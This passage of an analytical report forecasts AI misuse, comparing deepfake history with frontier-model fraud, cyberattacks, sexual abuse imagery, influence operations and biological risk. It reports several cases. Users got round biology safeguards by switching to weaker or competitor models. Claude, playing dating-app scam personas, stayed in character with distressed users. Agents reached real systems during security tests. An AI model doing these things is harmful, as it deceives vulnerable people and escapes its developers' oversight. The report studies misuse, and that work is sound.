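The first-users rule would have clearly predicted sexual videos of women, because the first users were making them of actresses and, within weeks, of former girlfriends. Forecasts based on existing crime would have varied with the crimes the forecaster started from. Chesney and Citron started from cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography and correctly expected mostly female victims. Someone who investigated email scams would have expected fraud, which has turned out to cause the largest recorded losses.

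Hwang came closest to using the last rule. In a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he asked why a propagandist would choose a deepfake when a cruder fake sometimes works equally well. His NATO forecast of the same year gave the example of a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that people circulated as a picture of Congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. Paris and Donovan (2019), who coined the term "cheap fake", had also argued that deceiving people never required advanced software. This reasoning held up in the 2020 campaign.

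But Hwang compared the options only for propagandists. An abuser who wants a sexual video of a particular woman has no good alternative to a deepfake, and neither does a blackmailer without real pictures. One expert told Knowable Magazine that "unsophisticated perpetrators no longer require nudes or a sex tape" to threaten someone, because they can fake the images. Hwang described the Reddit forum and its face-swapping app in the NATO forecast, but as an example of how quickly software spreads. He expected simple face swaps to become less of a threat as more people made them, since researchers would have more samples to train detectors on. That may be true of propaganda, but detection does little for victims of sexual fakes.

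### The same rules on older technologies

The table shows whether each rule would have identified the main misuse on record. For deepfakes, the main misuse is the one with the most victims or, for fraud, the largest recorded losses. The table omits nineteenth-century photography, home video and photo editing because nobody counted private abuse at the time. The entries are reconstructions, since hardly anyone wrote down forecasts using these rules.

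| Rule | Deepfakes in 2018 | Radio | Telephone and email | Early web | Camera phones | Right out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main misuse on record | Sexual abuse; fraud by money lost | Propaganda | Fraud | Trade in CSAM | Covert filming and NCII | |
| Worst case | A swung election or a war: wrong | Wartime propaganda: right | Sabotaged networks: wrong | Instructions for weapons: wrong | Espionage: wrong | 1 |
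| New ability | Faked video, sexual or political: unclear | Speaking to millions at once: right | Strangers reaching people at home: right | Free copying of anything: unclear | Secret pictures anywhere: right | 3 |
| First users | Sexual videos of women: right | Interference by amateurs: wrong | Little misuse to extend: unclear | Pornography in general: unclear | Secret pictures in changing rooms: right | 2 |
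| Existing crime | Sexual abuse or fraud: right | Swindles: wrong | Swindles by post: right | Very little CSAM: wrong | Voyeurism: right | 3 |
| Gain over the alternative | Sexual abuse: right | Propaganda: right | Fraud: right | Trade in CSAM: right | Covert filming: right | 5 |

Forecasting from existing crime can fail, as the early web shows. The trade in CSAM seemed to have almost disappeared in the United States by the mid-1980s, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected very little of it online. But the web removed the obstacles that had kept the trade small. Forecasting from a technology's first use fails when a different group takes over, as when governments began to use radio after mostly amateurs had used it at first.

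The perfect score for gain over the alternative is less impressive than it looks, because anyone filling in that row today can choose gains that match what happened. In 2018, someone worried about elections could have argued that the gain from swinging one was enormous, and only a good estimate of the chance of success would have shown otherwise.

Researchers can sometimes measure part of the gain beforehand. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts to test how much useful information language models gave on romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. They broke each crime into a series of innocent-looking questions, as a real criminal might. The models helped relatively little unless the user tried hard to get round their safeguards. The tests covered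 only information, so they don't show how much a gang saves by letting a chatbot write to its victims.

The middling scores could easily be luck. Suppose each technology had three plausible main misuses and someone picked one at random each time. They would get at least three out of five right about 21% of the time. If five people did this independently, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got three or more right. Five out of five would happen by luck only once in 243 attempts, but that calculation assumes the person picking doesn't know the answers.

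A fairer test would describe a technology as it stood in its first year, disguise its name, and ask each person to apply one rule. Until someone runs that test, the first-users rule has a practical advantage despite its lower score, because it needs no estimates and so leaves forecasters less room to reach the answer they already expected.

### A forecast based on past use

Bariach and colleagues used this rule in their 2024 taxonomy of the harms from AI-generated likenesses. They reviewed research on online harms, mostly from deepfakes, and sorted the harms into seven groups: reputational, sexual, child sexual abuse, security, representational (such as stereotyped portrayals), misinformation, and "illocutionary". Illocutionary harm means forcing someone to speak, as when a politician has to deny something that never happened.

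Bariach and colleagues reasoned that people would probably use image generators to make explicit pictures because earlier deepfake software had been used disproportionately for that. They cited the 96% estimate from 2019 and a second estimate of 90–95%, but their inference didn't depend on the exact number.

Later events matched the forecast, most visibly when Grok's users produced millions of sexualised images. Bariach and colleagues also warned that simple tools for altering photographs would let people bully children with fake pictures, as students in many countries have reportedly done. They extended their point about forced denials from public figures to private people, who would have to petition websites to remove pictures. That held up too, as victims in Australia later described having to prove that images of them were fake.

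The taxonomy also repeated experts' warnings that image generators would probably affect the 2024 American election, but researchers later found no measurable effect on the result. The forecast based on past use did better than the one based on current worries.

It was also an easier forecast to make, because Bariach and colleagues were partly describing a trend already under way. By 2024 journalists had already found people making CSAM with image generators, and Australia's online safety regulator had received reports of children using these tools to bully one another. Bariach and colleagues gave no numbers or dates and did not rank their seven groups, so we can't tell how confident they were that sexual harm would exceed the others.

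### What makes a misuse forecast scoreable

The 2018 cocktail wager is still a good model for forecasts because it named an event, a count and a date, so everyone could agree on who had won.

In May 2022, Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked whether the losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre for that year would reach $9 billion, a 30% rise from the 2021 total of $6.9 billion. Losses rose 49%, to $10.3 billion. The question was easy to settle, but it covered all internet crime, so the answer gave no information about AI.

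Loosely worded forecasts are hard to grade even when they have a deadline. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2023 it predicted that a generative AI company would face an investigation for misuse in the 2024 election. The grade a year later was "partial", with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). A 2025 prediction that a deepfake or AI-agent cyberattack would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations received the same grade. The UN Security Council did discuss AI, but no attack was known to have prompted the discussion.

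Read strictly, both predictions were wrong. State of AI Report's *Predictions* has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if a partial counts as a miss and 57% if it counts as half a hit. *Predictions* also says that a forecast must have a date by which it can be proved wrong.

Phrases that require judgement cause similar problems. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether, before 2025, people would "widely" attribute a theft of more than $10 million of intellectual property to an AI cyberattack. The 63 forecasters gave this a 5% chance. The question specifies an amount and a date, but readers could disagree about how many people have to blame AI for the attribution to count as "widely" made.

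Forecasters of misuse also need to say who will do the counting. Someone who predicted in 2024 that NCMEC would receive a million AI-linked reports in 2025 would have been right, but only because Amazon ticked a box marking its reports as AI-linked. It would have been better to forecast how many files NCMEC's own staff would label as AI-generated.

### Who should be on the panel?

Expert panels are not clearly better than other careful forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 people to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Both did far better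 than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no good evidence that it beat continuing the trend. This favours rules that extend past patterns, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists gave 24.6%.

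Specialist knowledge also helps more in some subjects than in others. *Long range subjective probability* examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. We don't know whether deepfake misuse is a subject where specialists do better. Dodge and Johnstone's advisory suggests that experience with abusive partners helped, but it is only one example.

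Mixing different kinds of people should help for a mathematical reason. If forecasters' errors all have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts leaves this fraction of the original variance:

r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging 31 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 leaves 61% of a single forecaster's error variance. Averaging five forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 36%. A small mixed panel can therefore be more accurate than a large one whose members read the same news and share the same worries.

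Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this effect among AI forecasters. Many of the leading language models made very similar predictions on yes-or-no questions, so adding more of them helped little. The best combinations included accurate models that made different mistakes. Human panels may behave differently, but combining their forecasts also helps less when the members make the same mistakes.

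The list of threats that the London workshop's 31 delegates rated did not include faked sexual images, so no method of combining their scores could have moved the subject up the ranking. An advocate for victims would have been most useful when the organisers were drawing up that list.

### Can anyone score the surveys of 2025 and 2026?

Many recent surveys still collect opinions that no event could contradict. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), for example, 54 experts rated threats in different fields, and audio deepfakes scored 5.65 in finance, a rating that no count of fraud could show to be too high or too low.

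Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, went further by asking for probabilities. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, but it could also be intangible, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which is much harder to verify.

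The panel gave eighteen risks a probability of at least 10% and another six at least 5%, which adds up to an expected 2.1 or more risks reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030. This total holds even if the risks are linked, because expected numbers always add, though one disaster might count under several risks. If none has occurred by then, that will be weak evidence against the panel's forecasts, because linked risks tend to occur together or not at all.

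The Forecasting Research Institute asks more precise questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so the results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026. The panel forecast the losses the FBI will report under each of two scenarios. A simple benchmark is to assume that the 26% growth from 2024 to 2025 continues.

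| Losses reported to the FBI | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | If 2025's growth rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | about $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | about $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | about $83 billion |

The FBI's next report will allow a first check of these numbers. Many of the respondents expected deepfakes and other AI deception to drive the losses, but the totals can't show whether AI deception was the cause.

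The same panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The question is well defined, except that it is hard to decide whether AI caused an event. But a million separate cases of faked nude pictures would not meet its threshold, because no single case would be large enough.

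None of the six findings the institute highlights concerns sexual abuse. A comparable question on that subject would be easy to write, because NCMEC's staff already record how many children they learn offenders have directly victimised with AI-made CSAM. Forecasters could predict that number for 2027.

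## Which misuse of frontier AI models is likely to dominate?

Over the next two years, fraud will probably harm more people than any other misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Cyberattacks could overtake it, because these models are quickly getting better at breaking into networks. Most AI-generated sexual abuse imagery will probably still come from older or smaller image tools, and most influence operations will probably continue to reach few people. Biological attacks may still deserve the most worry, because one success could kill a huge number of people, although no attack carried out with a model's help is known.

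### What each source can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on the misuse they have caught. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described two scam networks, an attempt to gather information on Americans, and four covert influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focuses on hackers. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tracks attacks, and the AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

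| Source | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Users of their own models whom staff have caught | Undetected users and other companies' models |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Use of Google's Gemini models, and break-ins that its incident-response firm investigates | Victims who never call in such a firm |
| NCSC | Incidents that organisations report | Unreported attacks, and AI use that nobody noticed |
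| AI Security Institute | What models can do in tests | Whether anyone is doing it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Published research | Whatever researchers haven't yet measured |

Nobody can rank the channels of misuse by counting the cases AI companies report. Anthropic, for example, describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

Misuse of open-weight models leaves no such record, because people can run them on their own computers. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. Refusals can also move misuse out of a developer's view. One platform that resold access to several companies' models used a competitor's model for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's model refused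 to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help.

### Fraud

Bengio and colleagues cover scams, blackmail and NCII together in about five pages, compared with about seven pages each for influence, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They also say that systematic data on scams and NCII remain limited.

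The largest recent case of a model talking directly to victims is a fraud. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, on which about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or about 94 each, and users had to pay once they had used up a quota. Sending that many messages by hand would have taken about 170 workers, each writing 1,000 a day. Some users told a persona about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude, playing the persona, stayed in character.

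The studio hired real people to appear on live video calls and follow users back on social media. It could have tried deepfakes for the calls, but low-paid workers apparently did the job well enough.

OpenAI described a similar business in Cambodia, which posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate messages and estimate how much each victim could still pay. Judging by their own messages, they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Targeted adverts seem to have mattered more than the quality of the AI text in bringing in victims.

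These cases support the idea that chatbots help fraudsters more than voice clones do, because chatbots replace paid staff. The FBI reported $893 million in AI-linked losses for 2025, but we can't tell from that total how much went to gangs like these.

### Cyberattack

Developers and government testers treat cyberattacks as a high priority, and the evidence increasingly supports this. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first model to reach that threshold. The rating means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

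On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help and with no deliberately planted way in. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measured the model's ability, and breaking into a defended company with the public version would be much harder.

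Criminals already use weaker models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, about 560 of which (67.3%) used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In the cases Anthropic published in September, none of the hackers used its strongest models.

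For most of 2026, warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks outpaced the attacks themselves. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. The article doesn't give the size of the rise.

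Two trends suggest that it will continue. The AI Security Institute measures the longest cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut its estimate of this length's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. After a year, models would handle tasks almost three times as long at the old rate and almost six times as long at the new one.

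Open-weight models are also catching up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* treats the four-month gap as the time defenders have to prepare. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

### Sexual abuse and harassment

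None of the seven cases in OpenAI's report concerns sexual abuse, and Anthropic's report has no section on it. This is partly because Claude doesn't generate images and NCMEC already counts the CSAM that companies report. But no comparable tipline counts NCII of adults, so a misuse report is one of the few places where a company could tell the public how much of it staff have found.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Harms that older models can already cause fit that scope poorly, even if they have many victims.

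The abuse is well documented elsewhere. Maras describes Operation Cumberland, a 2025 operation involving 19 countries in which police arrested people linked to a platform for AI-made CSAM. A more capable model adds little to this kind of abuse. Kamachee and colleagues trace most of it to a few open-weight image models. Frontier developers contribute most to it when they release an image tool with weak safeguards to a large audience, as X did with Grok.

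Harassment may change more. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine over tens of millions of rows of stolen records, then published it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The London workshop ranked AI-assisted stalking low on the grounds that such crimes can't be carried out at scale. The search engine is only one case, but it weakens that argument, because one person made it easy for many others to find their targets.

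### Influence operations

Persuasion still worries experts, and Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing. But the operations that companies catch rarely reach many people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but most drew little visible response. Russian state outlets reached more people because they already had audiences. OpenAI found that some posts from a single batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting account was.

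Anthropic's staff often detect an operation while the people behind it are still preparing it, and banning them keeps its reach low. Staff can't directly observe what happens after the material leaves Claude, and the operations that succeeded may have gone undetected.

Some operations aim to silence people, so counting persuaded voters would not measure their effect. The Chinese effort that OpenAI uncovered involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It filed abusive reports against dissidents' profiles and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. Another group used Claude to impersonate a real activist and talk to his contacts inside Iran. The victims are individuals, as in sexual abuse, and they may suffer even if public opinion doesn't change.

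### Help with biological weapons

Companies restrict biology especially tightly. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

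Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could be used for harm as well as for medicine. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was for work on the virus family that includes smallpox. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

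Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Its staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that skilled people want help from these models and will evade restrictions to get it, but not that anyone is building a weapon. A company reading a chat log can rarely tell a vaccine project from a weapons project.

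This list of five channels may omit a large harm, a mistake the London workshop also made. The Malian platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards, a thousand times the number of people the dating apps reached. If being watched counts as harm, state surveillance could affect more people than fraud does.

### Should common harms come first?

The history of deepfakes could be read as advice to deal with common harms first. But frequency is not expected harm.

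Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a model's help to start an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, although most years would have none. The 1% is invented, but the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave most AI risks a chance of catastrophe equivalent to 2% a year or more.

This expected toll compares with a low American estimate of about 950,000 new adult victims of faked sexual images a year. The two harms would be equal if one death counted as much as 95 of those cases. Most people would probably count a death as worse than that, so the outbreak would rank first. If the yearly chance of an outbreak were 0.01%, however, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, and a death would have to count as much as 9,500 cases for the harms to be equal. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows.

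Past counts are not enough to estimate the yearly chance of an outbreak. If the true chance were 1% a year, eight years without an outbreak would still be 92% likely, so the absence of outbreaks since 2018 is little evidence that the chance is zero rather than 1%. It would take about 300 years without an outbreak to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The relevant record is even shorter, because the models that companies worry about are only a year or two old. With sexual deepfakes, by contrast, anyone who looked in 2018 could find victims.

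This also weakens the case that a rare disaster would dominate. Quiet years can neither refute nor support a 1% estimate, so people could justify any budget by choosing a small probability to suit it. The estimate should also cover only the risk that AI adds. If the outbreak had a 1% chance each year without AI and models raised it to 1.1%, they would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, not 10,000. Evidence on this must come from testing how much models help people with real laboratory work, and from attempted misuse of the kind Anthropic described.

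Bengio and colleagues call the policy problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or may leave people exposed if they wait.

One sensible approach is to budget separately for rare and common harms. The two need different people, and progress is easier to measure on common harms. A company can learn within months whether a new filter reduces faked nudes, but it can't learn from experience whether a filter prevented a pandemic. If all harms are ranked together, the one with the most alarming estimate can take nearly the whole budget, though there is little reason to think that adding another researcher to a crowded problem achieves more than assigning the first to a neglected one.

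Neglected common harms also give warning of rare ones. People who wanted sexual images quickly got round the safeguards on an open-weight image model, and others could do the same to an open-weight model that can help attack a network or alter a virus. Different kinds of misuse also share routes of access. The dating-app studio, some of the biologists and the laboratories copying Claude all reached the model through resellers or networks of fake accounts. Closing those networks to stop fraud also makes it harder to get dangerous help with biology.

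### Where the comparison with deepfakes fails

An agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out a series of steps, can do most of the job, whereas a face-swapper only makes a picture and leaves the rest to a person. One criminal group in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic argues that automation lowers an attacker's costs without changing the possible rewards, so more targets become worth attacking. Cheaper image tools widened the range of targets for sexual abuse in the same way.

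The NCSC's November warning is a reason for caution, because none of the weaknesses attackers were using was new, and the agents' tools didn't let the agents do anything a typical attacker couldn't. So far the uplift has mostly been in the speed and number of attacks, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase both while leaving attackers' goals much the same.

Using AI to find unknown flaws could be a bigger change, because few attackers have a cheap alternative. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which Google staff believe an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. Google may have stopped the planned attack before it began. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one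 month.

Defenders can use the same skill, whereas an image generator offers no similar help to the woman in a faked picture. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a patch protects only organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so.

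Agents can also do damage when nobody is misusing them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Maras puts harm without a misuser in a separate category, "crimes by the machine". The history of deepfakes doesn't help predict this kind of harm, because every deepfake had a person behind it.

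### Expectations to check by the end of 2028

The probabilities in this table are rough judgements, and each row names someone who could settle it.

| Channel | Expectation | Who would settle it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reported AI-linked losses for 2027 exceed $2 billion | FBI, in its 2028 report | 75% |
| Cyberattack | By the end of 2027, an open-weight model breaks through the December 2026 test network, or a harder one, without human help | AI Security Institute | 70% |
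| Cyberattack | By the end of 2028, the NCSC publicly blames AI-powered malware for interrupting an essential British service | NCSC | 50% |
| Sexual abuse | Across 2026 and 2027, NCMEC learns of more child victims of AI-made CSAM than the 275 or so of the previous two years | NCMEC | 90% |
| Influence operations | By the end of 2028, no court, election authority or peer-reviewed study has concluded that AI-made content changed the winner of a national election | Courts, election authorities and journals | 90% |
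| Biological weapons | By the end of 2027, an AI company other than Anthropic publishes cases of suspected biological misuse | AI companies | 80% |
| Biological weapons | By the end of 2028, no government has publicly attributed a death to a biological attack planned with a model's help | Governments | 96% |

If total reported losses keep growing at 26% a year and AI's share stays the same, AI-linked losses will reach about $1.4 billion in 2027. At that growth rate, they would reach $2 billion only if AI were used more or more victims mentioned it.

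The forecast for open-weight models allows a gap of 13 months, longer than any the AI Security Institute has measured. It could still fail if the institute doesn't publish a test. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but this report puts the probability at only 50%, because victims may not learn how they were attacked and the agency may not disclose it.

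Kenya's 2027 election will be an early test for influence operations, since Anthropic has already caught a pro-government operator preparing fake grassroots posts for it.

The prediction in the last row will probably come true, but we will learn very little from it. Even with a 1% chance of an attack each year, two years would pass without one 98% of the time. The number of companies that publicly report attempted misuse is a better early sign, because attempts should become visible before an attack succeeds.
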